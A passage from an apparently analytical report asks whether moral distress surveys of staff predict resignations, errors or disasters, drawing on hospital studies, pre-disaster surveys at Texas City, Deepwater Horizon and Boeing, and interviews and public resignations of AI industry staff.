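One Swedish result seems to suggest that distress does not lead staff to leave. Fischer Grönlund and colleagues compared scores on the Moral Distress Thermometer with answers to the MMD-HP's question about past departures. Staff who had considered leaving a position but stayed averaged 3.73 out of 10. Those who had left a position averaged 1.92, not much more than the 1.64 average for those who had never considered leaving.

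The timing of the measurement probably explains this result. The thermometer covers the past two weeks, and everyone who answered was working at the hospital at the time. The people who had "left" had left an earlier position, perhaps years before, so their score describes the job they moved to. How they would have scored just before leaving is unknown. Leaving may have relieved their distress by getting them away from the obstacle. They may also be people who act on an objection quickly and so never build up much distress. With 80 people split into three groups, chance may have played a part too.

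The Texan surgeons show a similar pattern on the longer questionnaire. The eight who had considered leaving a position but stayed had a median score of 111.5, and the three who had left had a median of 58. Three people are too few to support any conclusion, and their scores varied widely, with quartiles of 28 and 251.

If leaving does relieve people, a ward's average distress score can fall even though nothing on the ward has improved. Suppose that three of ten nurses circle 8 on the thermometer and the other seven circle 2, for an average of 3.8. The three resign, and their replacements, who have not yet run into the obstacle, circle 2. The average drops to 2.0, and anyone who saw only the scores would think the ward had improved. A hospital that wants to use distress as a warning therefore has to compare the scores with its list of resignations, and should ask people about their distress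 when they leave.

### Studies that followed staff over time

Prospective studies, which measure distress first and the outcome later, are better evidence than a single survey. Two studies large enough to be informative had different results, and both measured intentions to leave instead of actual departures.

Maunder (2023) used surveys of staff at a Toronto teaching hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The analysis covered 151 people in jobs with close patient contact, who completed the MMD-HP in spring 2021. In early 2022, about nine months later, 127 of them answered a question about whether they were considering leaving.

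| Moral distress in spring 2021 | Considering leaving the job | Considering leaving healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–5) | 5% | 0% |
| Medium (6–64) | 15% | 20% |
| High (65–432) | 21% | 17% |

The prediction held after adjustment for burnout, age and type of job. But nearly all the difference was between people with almost no distress and everyone else. In the medium group, 35% were considering leaving, compared with 38% in the high group. A score of 6 out of 432 indicated nearly as much risk as a score of 200, so the study gives little support to the idea that managers should worry more as the score rises.

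The Toronto survey also did not ask about leaving until the end. Some people with high distress in spring 2021 may already have been considering leaving, so their distress may not have come first.

In *Ethical value conflicts in healthcare and their effects on nurses' health*, Larsman, Pousette and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking about turnover intention at both ends of the study. They surveyed nurses at six Swedish hospitals in the winter of 2019–20 and again a year later. The questionnaire had 19 items, including eight from the revised Moral Distress Scale. Nurses rated how often each kind of ethical conflict occurred and how stressful it was when it did. The researchers kept the two ratings separate and split the frequency ratings by whether the conflicts came from a lack of resources or from unsuitable organisational structures or relations among staff.

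In the first survey, nurses who faced more conflicts were more inclined to leave. Intention to leave had a correlation of 0.34 with resource conflicts, 0.29 with structural conflicts, and 0.12 with how stressful the conflicts were. None of the three predicted intention to leave a year later, once the analysis controlled for each nurse's initial intention.

Larsman and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have hidden an effect, because the second survey fell during one of its peaks, when nurses may, out of solidarity, have put off thinking about leaving. The study's design could also have hidden an effect, because the longitudinal analysis covered only the 965 nurses who answered both surveys and were still in the same care unit. Hundreds of the 1,817 nurses in the first analysis did not answer the second survey, and some of them had presumably left. If distress had driven those nurses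 out, the longitudinal analysis would have excluded the people who showed the effect.

Adjusting for earlier intentions also makes the test strict, because distress must predict a *further* rise in the wish to leave. A nurse who had been distressed for years and had long since decided to go would add nothing to the result.

The claim that distress predicts departures rests mostly on staff saying they might leave. The next step would be for more hospitals to match distress scores to later personnel records, which show who resigned and when.

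### Errors and the quality of care

Fewer studies look at errors than at departures. Of those considered here, one used recorded events and two relied on nurses' own answers.

AONL's *ICU staff moral distress may not be linked to adverse events* summarises a 2019 study by Dodek, Norena and colleagues, *Moral distress in intensive care unit personnel*. The researchers compared distress among staff in 13 intensive care units with records of medication errors and five selected kinds of adverse event over two years. They concluded that moral distress was "generally not associated" with either.

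This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against using distress to find unsafe units, though the small sample of 13 units weakens it. A simple correlation across 13 units has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.3 would be useful to know about, but a study of this size would miss it more than four times out of five.

The one exception to the general finding was that where nurses had more moral distress, they intercepted more near misses for each drug error that reached a patient. Dodek and colleagues suggest that distress may cause both hypervigilance and distraction. A nurse who no longer trusts the ward may check every label twice, but may also lose sleep and misread one. If both happen, the effects could cancel out, leaving no overall link with errors. Alternatively, conscientious nurses may both catch more mistakes and mind more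 when something stops them from giving good care.

Medication errors may also be the wrong outcome to measure. In both the Japanese and Texan surveys, the top-ranked situation was continuing aggressive treatment at a family's insistence when the respondent thought it was not in the patient's interest. The nurse may be right that this treatment is doing harm, but a team can give it without making an error, so the harm would not appear in a log of wrong doses and falls. A null result on errors is therefore weak evidence about whether staff were right that patients were getting the wrong care.

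Error records also have a weakness, because they depend on staff to report errors. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, summarises a 2011 survey of critical care nurses about moral distress and medication errors. The nurses described many barriers to reporting errors, and those with more burnout saw less point in reporting them. If worn-out staff report less, the worst units may record the fewest errors. Any real link between distress and errors would then look weaker in the records, or even reversed.

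Larsman and colleagues asked nurses to rate patient safety in their own care unit, from poor to excellent. In the first survey, the ratings were lower where nurses met more ethical conflicts, with correlations of –0.24 for conflicts over resources and –0.32 for structural conflicts. But the ratings had zero correlation with how stressful the nurses found the conflicts.

That zero matters for anyone who hopes to use distress as a warning. The number of conflicts was somewhat related to how safe nurses thought the unit was, but how stressful they found the conflicts was not. The MMD-HP total combines the two ratings, so it may obscure the useful one. However, nurses rated how stressful a conflict was *when it occurred*, so a nurse who had met a conflict once could give it the same stress rating as a nurse who met it every day.

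### Indirect evidence from burnout

Researchers have studied how burnout relates to patient safety far more than how moral distress does. Panagioti and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of physicians, and Li and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of nurses. Both found that more burnout goes with worse patient safety. This is indirect evidence about moral distress, and it is only as strong as the link between distress and burnout.

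*Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, reports a modest correlation of 0.32 between moral distress and burnout, so the two share about 10% of their variation. If burnout correlated with errors at 0.3, and were the only connection between distress and errors, the correlation between distress and errors would be 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.1, too small to help a manager choose which ward to inspect. The real figure could be higher if distress has some other connection with errors, or lower if distressed nurses are also more watchful.

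The same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.48 between burnout and turnover intention. Results varied widely across studies, and the true average could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.66. Burnout seems to predict who wants to leave at least as well as moral distress does.

The Toronto study suggests that burnout and moral distress each contribute to the other. Staff who had become detached from their patients by autumn 2020 reported more moral distress the following spring, and those with more moral distress in spring reported more exhaustion and detachment nine months later. The second finding is weaker because the analysis did not adjust for earlier burnout. Maunder also cautions that distress was measured only once and may have been there all along. If burnout does lead to distress, a high score on a ward may partly reflect last year's workload rather than anything now stopping staff from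 doing the right thing.

### Shared answers, earlier errors and short staffing

When the same nurse rates both distress and safety, a bad mood can affect both answers. Larsman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single questionnaire may have inflated their correlations, especially those from the first survey.

The questions also overlap. One item on ethical conflict in the Swedish study was about not feeling confident that care was of high quality. Nurses who said this happened often would rate patient safety lower, since they were answering nearly the same question twice. The MMD-HP has the same problem. In Toronto, its highest-scoring items included poor care caused by a lack of resources or by bad communication in the team, so a high total is partly a report that care is bad. That report may well be accurate and useful, but a second, similar report from the same nurse does not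 confirm it.

Reverse causation is a second difficulty, because an error can cause distress. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose after a manager refuses to send more staff, and the patient nearly dies. The nurse may feel awful for months and report high distress on every survey item about staffing. If researchers surveyed the ward during that time, they could wrongly conclude that the distress had led to the error. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure distress first, count only later errors, and adjust for earlier ones.

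A staff shortage can also cause distress, errors and resignations together, and the resignations then make the shortage worse. Among the Swedish nurses, unsafe staffing was the second most frequent source of ethical conflict and the most stressful one. *Linking Work Environment to Turnover Intention* (Alrashedi, Almaslamani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a poor work environment makes emergency nurses want to leave by causing moral distress. But it surveyed the nurses only once, so the data would look much the same if a poor environment caused distress and the wish to leave separately.

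Distress caused by short staffing is still a sign of danger, but the hospital could check the staff roster instead, which is quicker than a questionnaire and does not depend on anyone's mood. Measuring distress is most useful where the obstacle leaves no record, as when a senior physician dismisses a nurse's objection.

Larsman and colleagues suggest why a staff shortage might affect nurses before it affects patients. Nurses can make up for missing colleagues by working faster, which protects patients for a while but wears out the nurses. They can do less about a badly designed organisation, so its effects reach patients more directly. If this is right, a ward could have exhausted, distressed nurses and good safety records for some time before the records deteriorated. Distress would then be a leading indicator, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing their results, and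 they did not follow any ward until its safety declined.

### Individuals and wards

Most of these correlations compare individuals, whereas a hospital looking for unsafe practice needs to compare wards. Suppose all the wards are equally safe, and each has a few gloomy nurses who report a lot of distress and rate safety low. Distress and safety ratings would correlate across the hospital, but comparing ward averages would not help it find unsafe practice.

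For each question, Larsman and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in answers that lay between care units rather than between nurses in the same unit. The ICC was 0.38 for how often nurses had to prioritise between patients and 0.27 for how often staffing was unsafe, so nurses in the same unit agreed to some extent. It was much lower, from 0.03 to 0.18, for how *stressful* they found each conflict.

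The ICC determines how far anyone can trust a unit's average. If *k* nurses answer, the reliability of the average is:

Reliability = (*k* × ICC) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

With ten nurses in a unit, their average rating of how often staffing was unsafe would have a reliability of about 0.79, which is respectable. Their average rating of how stressful they found it, with an ICC of 0.14, would have a reliability of 0.62. One item was about taking no action when a medical error had gone unreported, which is surely among the clearest signs of a poor safety culture. The ICC for its frequency was 0.01, so a ten-nurse average would have a reliability of about 0.09. The unit a nurse worked in was almost no help in predicting the answer. Perhaps nurses seldom learn of such errors, or perhaps the habit of staying quiet varies more from person to person than from unit to unit.

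The Swedish study also split each nurse's score into the unit's average and the nurse's distance from that average, and tested whether each predicted the following year's results. Units with more frequent conflicts over resources had lower ratings for team effectiveness a year later, by about 0.19 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of frequency. Within units, nurses who saw more structural conflicts than their colleagues later rated the team lower, by about 0.13 points. Both effects are small, and both rely on nurses' ratings of their own teams.

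Neither the unit averages nor the individual differences predicted the patient safety rating. For structural conflicts at the unit level, the estimate was –0.13 on a five-point scale, with a plausible range of about –0.29 to 0.03, so a moderate effect is still possible. The safety rating was also a crude measure because it came from a single question.

### How well do the three claims hold up?

Hospital studies give some support to the claim that distress *indicates* unsafe conditions, though most of the evidence comes from staff who reported both the distress and the conditions. Staff report more ethical conflict where they think care is less safe, and how often the conflicts occur is more informative than the distress. A test against recorded errors did not confirm the link, but it was small and may have counted the wrong kind of harm. A better test is feasible. It would need about 85 wards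 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between wards. Larsman and colleagues had 190 care units in their longitudinal analysis, but they had no independent check on safety, such as an audit of patient records.

None of the studies shows that distress *causes* mistakes. The Canadian finding on near misses could even mean that some distressed nurses are more careful. The burnout studies make a harmful effect plausible, since a nurse whose distress turns into exhaustion may well make more mistakes. But the links from distress to exhaustion and from exhaustion to mistakes are only correlations, and short staffing could explain both.

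Whether distress appears early enough to serve as a warning depends on what the hospital wants to predict. For resignations, there is weak evidence from Toronto that distress gives several months' warning and none from Sweden, and in both places the outcome measured was the intention to resign. For errors, no study here has shown that distress rises first. The closest evidence is a small drop in team effectiveness a year after Swedish nurses reported a lack of resources, but this was predicted by how often they had met the problem, not by how distressed they were.

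## Have staff surveys given warning of disasters in other industries?

Before at least three well-known disasters, staff told surveyors about pressure, fear or unsafe conditions. These cases show that a survey can pick up real danger, but they don't show how often an alarming survey is not followed by a disaster, because the public learned of these surveys only after people had died. Studies of whole industries find a modest link between what staff say and how safely a site runs. None of the surveys measured moral distress.

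### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower, and the escaping vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of what managers knew beforehand.

The plant manager, Don Parus, had ordered a survey in late 2004. According to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, he wanted the "brutal facts" about staff attitudes after a fatal accident that September. The Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported in January 2005. Staff ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest. The report described production pressure that seemed to force managers to compromise safety, and an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic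 incidents". It also cited many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after staff pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now".

The refinery's leaders accepted the report's findings and presented the main ones to two senior BP executives in February. Parus summarised the report for all the plant's supervisors on 17 March, six days before the explosion. But BP had already asked the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%, and Parus had got less than half of the cut reversed. The refinery's safety campaign focused on making workers follow rules, although much of the danger came from worn-out equipment. BP executives decided against intervening further because injury rates had improved.

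Executives relied on the refinery's injury rate, which mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls, that have little to do with the risk of an explosion. In July 2004 the refinery reported its best injury rate ever, yet leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff opinion was a better guide on this point, because workers had noticed the mismatch and thought managers were "too worried about seat belts".

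However, the survey was only one of many warnings. Three people had died at the refinery in 2004, and a business plan dated 15 March 2005 predicted that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Managers also knew that three pieces of equipment needed for a safe start-up were faulty, but the start-up went ahead without repairs. A better survey seems unlikely to have changed much.

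In the previous five years, operators had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups without reporting it. People who have gradually come to accept a risk may not think to mention it in a survey.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, told Energy Voice that the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned it in November 2009 to study Transocean's safety culture. The inspectors surveyed at least 40 workers on the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010, according to the World Socialist Web Site's (2010) summary of a New York Times story.

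*Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (Bend Bulletin, 2010) reports that many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, and that workers said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig". *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010) quotes a passage from the Times reporting that some workers thought equipment was unreliable because managers put drilling ahead of planned maintenance.

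A separate inspection of the rig's equipment supported the complaint about maintenance. It found that parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. Most of the hospital studies lacked this kind of independent check.

The Eblin Group's *Fear Kills* quotes a passage saying that almost everyone in the survey felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on those within the rig's control. But fewer than half felt they could report an action that had created a risk, such as dropping something from a height, without reprisals, according to press accounts. A manager who read only the first result would have been reassured. Perhaps workers felt free to point out a hazard but not to admit a mistake.

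Transocean had little time to respond, because the explosion came five weeks after the survey ended. The case is also weaker evidence than Texas City, because it rests on press accounts of a confidential report.

### Boeing, 2016 and 2024

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, played a central role in both.

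In November 2016, at the height of the work to get the 737 MAX approved, Boeing surveyed employees who carry out safety approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. More than 520 took part. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft states that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% had experienced it more than once, or about 31% of all respondents. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role. Tangel and Pasztor (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

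Boeing's presentation of the results had "Next Steps" in its title, so someone there evidently meant to act on them. Boeing's chief engineer later told Congress that the company had trained managers in how to treat these employees, and that the FAA had audited the follow-up and agreed with it. The chief executive emphasised that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. Congress got the survey from a whistleblower, not from the documents Boeing handed over, according to Bloomberg's *Congress eyes internal employee survey in Boeing Max probe*.

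Whatever Boeing did doesn't seem to have worked quickly. In a 2019 survey, 44% of these employees reported undue pressure, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In the next survey, 49% said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* reports that nearly a quarter of those surveyed still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

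The 2016 survey is only loosely connected to the crashes. It covered staff working on several kinds of airliner, and the first crash came almost two years later. The pressures it identified could have led Boeing to check whether its staff were rushing approvals, but they did not indicate a problem with MCAS. In June 2016, Boeing engineers had separately questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, but their colleagues largely dismissed those concerns or left them unresolved.

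The House report also describes a case that looks much more like moral distress. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to stop the production line because exhausted staff were working under too much schedule pressure. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired in frustration that August. The first crash followed less than three months later, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. After a disaster, people can mistake an earlier warning for a prediction of it, even when the warning was about a different problem.

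After the crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel began work in March 2023, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews. According to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation, partly because a manager who decided an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report. Employees also doubted that the company's anonymous reporting system was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems.

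The panel had been at work for ten months when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Its report came out the following month (Koenig, 2024), too late to warn the public. The report's findings include no survey percentages. A panel member told the Senate Commerce Committee that members had reviewed thousands of survey responses but had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and promised to track each one. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that staff answered every original question more positively in November 2025 than nine months earlier. That is encouraging, but it comes from the company, and better answers don't by themselves show that the aircraft are safer.

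### The surveys nobody hears about

The public knows about the Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and 2016 Boeing surveys because investigators, journalists and a whistleblower revealed them after a disaster. If a refinery has an alarming survey and then runs for ten years without an explosion, nobody is likely to publish the results. Companies have little reason to do so themselves, and much the same would be true of AI companies.

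Suppose 1,000 refineries survey their staff, and ten of them have a disaster in the next two years. Nine of those ten had alarming results. Whether the survey was any use depends on the other 990:

| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming surveys at the 990 refineries with no disaster | 300 | 890 |
| Chance of disaster after an alarming survey | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Chance of disaster after a reassuring survey | 0.1% | 1.0% |

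Sensitivity is 90% in both columns, but specificity is 70% in the first and 10% in the second, so an alarming survey is a useful warning in the first and worthless in the second. An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find the same nine warnings in either case. Real case studies also tend to overstate sensitivity, because a disaster that followed a cheerful survey is less likely to make the news.

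Limited evidence from other sites suggests that fear of blame is common. A 2004 survey across BP's business units found that "mistakes may be held against people", so Texas City was not unusual in this. According to *Culture of blame on Transocean rigs* (2010), British inspectors who visited four other Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009 praised the company's training but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Fear of blame was therefore a poor way to predict which rig would explode.

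Worry about a catastrophe may have been more distinctive. The Telos consultants told the refinery's managers that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people "closest to the valve". This was their impression, not a statistical comparison, but it drew on what they had seen elsewhere.

### Studies that include the safe sites

The best way to avoid the selection problem is to survey every site in an industry and compare the results with safety records. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) came close to this for American nuclear power in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. They used a survey from summer 2010 with 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those in operation. One of the two missing sites was taking part in another survey, and the other was left out by mistake.

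Staff rated 110 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers later dropped 50 of these, averaged each site's answers to the other 60, and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011. The table gives the correlations for seven of these measures. A negative number means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

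| Measure of performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | –0.37* | –0.27* |
| Allegations to the regulator about safety | –0.21 | –0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | –0.39* | –0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | –0.27* | –0.45* |
| Human error rate | –0.36* | –0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | –0.11 | –0.31* |
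| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | –0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations for the overall score, 13 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The overall score did about equally well in both years, with an average correlation across the 11 measures of –0.26 in the same year and –0.27 in the next. Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year links as stronger and more consistent, which is true of their more detailed analyses but not of the overall score.

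These correlations are modest. A correlation of –0.27 means that survey scores and shutdowns share about 7% of their variation. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from about –0.49 to –0.02. A regulator could reasonably use the scores to help decide which plants to inspect first, but not to declare a plant safe.

The next-year results also don't prove that a poor score comes before poor performance, because the researchers did not adjust them for performance in 2010. A plant that ran badly in both years would produce the same pattern. No plant had a catastrophe, so the study concerns lesser problems that might lead to one.

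Worker accidents had no significant link with the overall score in either year. This fits the case of Texas City, which had a good injury record but dangerous equipment. It also affects the interpretation of the wider research on safety climate, much of which uses injuries as the outcome.

Two large meta-analyses pooled that research. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found an average correlation of –0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and outcomes such as accidents and injuries, based on six studies. Beus and colleagues found –0.24 between organisational climate and injuries, based on 11. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which makes them larger than the raw correlations. At these levels, climate statistically accounts for between 6% and 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries.

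Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries, but an older meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke suggests the opposite. As Morrow and colleagues report it, the strength of the link between climate and accidents was 0.35 in six studies that counted accidents after the survey, and 0.22 in 25 studies that counted earlier ones. Six studies are not many, but together the findings suggest that climate predicts later injuries to some extent, and that some of the overall link comes from staff reacting to injuries that have already happened.

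Studies that followed the same workplaces over time, which Morrow and colleagues also review, had mixed results. One found that the safety climate of groups within a manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over the next five months. Another, lasting five years, found that climate predicted how safely people behaved, which in turn predicted the next year's accidents, but that climate did not predict those accidents directly. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found links in the expected direction, but they were not statistically significant, and the study, like the one of 13 intensive care units, was too small to be conclusive.

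### Which questions carried the warning?

These surveys covered fear, pressure and safety climate. A moral distress questionnaire would also cover whether something had stopped people from doing what they thought was right, and how much that had troubled them. Boeing's question about undue pressure comes closest, but an employee can feel pressure to approve a part and still refuse. The Texas City stories about units that could not "come down now" clearly describe a constraint, but not how distressed the workers were.

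Some questions were almost useless because nearly everyone gave the reassuring answer. At the nuclear plants, statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" had an average score of 6.54 out of 7 and little connection with most of the performance measures. Boeing's 97% has the same weakness, because people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

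Questions about fear of speaking up were more informative, but they did not distinguish well between nuclear plants. The study's published statistics imply that only about 2% of the variation in answers to these questions was between plants, compared with about 6% for the whole survey. Almost all the rest was between people at the same plant. With an average of 46 respondents, a plant's overall score had a reliability of about 0.73. With eight respondents, it would be about 0.3, which is too low to rely on. However, teams within a plant may differ more than plants do, and Christian and colleagues found that the safety climate of the work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

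Statements about what people at the plant do correlated with the next year's measures at least as strongly as statements about fear or priorities. The average correlation was –0.28 both for statements about whether staff promptly identify and report unsafe conditions and for those about whether managers make cautious decisions. It was –0.22 both for willingness to raise concerns and for whether safety takes priority over production. With 63 sites, these differences could easily be due to chance.

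The most useful answers in the disaster cases were about particular pieces of work. Deepwater Horizon's crew complained that drilling came before maintenance, which an inspector could check against the maintenance records. At Texas City, experienced contractors pointed out specific hazards that they said other plants in the area didn't have. Their fear was about equipment that someone could inspect, so it was much better evidence than a general fear of refineries would have been.

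## What is known about distress among people who build and test AI?

No published study appears to have used a validated moral distress scale on staff at a frontier AI lab, so nobody can say whether these staff are more distressed than nurses, or whether distress varies between labs. The evidence consists of interviews, public statements by employees, press reports and one much-quoted survey. The interviews give the clearest accounts of obstacles at work, but few of the people interviewed seem to work at frontier labs. The evidence from the labs is mostly about fear of the technology.

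### Interviews about blocked work

Most research on AI staff concerns "responsible AI", a broad term for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do such work in companies. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each, or about 2,900 people in total. That is roughly the number who answered the 2010 survey of American nuclear plants. Twenty-eight studies used surveys, with an average of 201 respondents, though a few samples of around 1,000 raise that average considerably. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so they offer little evidence about Chinese AI companies.

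Deng and colleagues conclude that staff have become more aware of ethical problems but often lack the training and organisational support to deal with them. The researchers also want more studies that follow people over time. Such studies are needed to find out whether distress rises before something goes wrong.

The closest match to Jameton's definition of moral distress comes from "Who Governs the Builders?", a set of in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers led by Alessia Vlasceanu. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers knew what they should do but were "unable to act on it". They described safeguards they wanted to add but could not, with obstacles that included deadlines, commercial pressure, and rewards for working fast instead of carefully. Vlasceanu also heard that raising concerns "costs you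 professionally".

These interviews are good evidence that people were blocked from acting on their concerns. They are weaker evidence of distress, because an engineer can be overruled without being troubled by it, and the university's announcement includes no measure of strain. It also omits the number of interviewees and the names of their employers. The interviewees worked in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, so some may work at a frontier lab. The risks they raised, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, differ from the dangerous abilities that frontier evaluators look for.

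Vlasceanu's study also describes "compliance theatre", in which a company produces policies and reports that show a commitment to ethics but does not consistently act on it. If this is common, an auditor who reads only the documents will miss obstacles that engineers could easily describe, which is a good reason to ask staff directly. The researchers plan a larger survey of engineers, which could include a moral distress scale that does not mention patients.

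*Beyond the Algorithm* reports "ethical fatigue" among practitioners, an unplanned finding of a doctoral study about bias in AI. The text gives the number of interviewees as nine, but the table of participants lists ten. Several said they were exhausted from repeatedly raising fairness with managers who dismissed it as impractical or unprofitable. One complained that "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (key performance indicators, the targets a company tracks). It is unclear from the interviews how much of this exhaustion came from being prevented from acting on ethical concerns and how much was burnout.

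Participants worked at large technology firms, start-ups, nonprofits and US government research programmes, and the study does not name a frontier lab. Six of the ten people in the table are founders or consultants. Founders may have no manager to overrule them, and consultants can often drop a client, so their position differs from that of an employee whose manager has set a release date. One participant described a company that had built ethical checks into its ordinary development process.

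Earlier interviews give more detail about how companies block this work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that some product teams refused to work with the ethics staff, who had no authority to insist on a review. Other teams asked for advice so close to launch that the ethics staff could get only a few of the necessary fixes made. Sometimes the ethics staff asked a manager to delay a launch, and the manager refused.

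That last case closely resembles the evaluator who wanted two more weeks, and it shows that managers in large technology companies were turning down such requests by 2023. But the interviewees' employers had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, so they did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller at the time. A few companies in the study gave ethics staff a formal role from the start of a project. The constraints on staff therefore varied between employers, and distress can help distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if they do.

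Raising objections may also be harder on some people than others. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff bore much of the risk of this work personally, and that this was particularly damaging to people from marginalised backgrounds. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues expected them to speak up for everyone who might be excluded, and one participant described becoming "the conscience in the room". Both studies are small, but if the pattern is general, two equally careful teams could report different amounts of distress because different people work in them.

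All these studies may overstate how often companies block this work. Engineers whose requests were refused have more reason to volunteer for an interview about ethics than engineers who got what they asked for. *Beyond the Algorithm* relied partly on participants to suggest trusted colleagues, who probably shared some of their views, and this may help explain why new themes stopped appearing after the seventh interview. Interviewers also usually hear only one side, and some managers who refused a delay may have had good reasons.

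### Resignations and open letters

The clearest public account of blocked work at a frontier lab came from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike had jointly led a team that studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. On leaving, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do. The complaint about computing power is especially useful because someone could check it against the records companies keep of which teams use their computers.

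Most of the later testimony concerns the dangers of AI in general. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. The blog post *The Safety Exodus* (Agatha, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that the world is in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. That passage expresses fear that is only partly about AI.

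Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes his claim that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later he told the BBC that there was "a strong chance" that AI would end humanity in the near term unless companies slowed down soon. His former colleagues were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

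Coxon's complaint was partly that both his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, acted irresponsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

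A race is a constraint, but every team at the company faces it, whether careful or careless. The complaints Nolan reports also lack details an inspector could use, such as the name of a test a manager cut short or a model the company released too early.

Coxon's comparison of the two companies gives another reason for caution. He says Anthropic's staff were more worried because they understood the risks better. If so, fear may partly reflect how much people know about AI risk, and a company could reduce it by hiring people who know less. Recruitment probably matters too. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so many of them would have been worried about AI before they joined.

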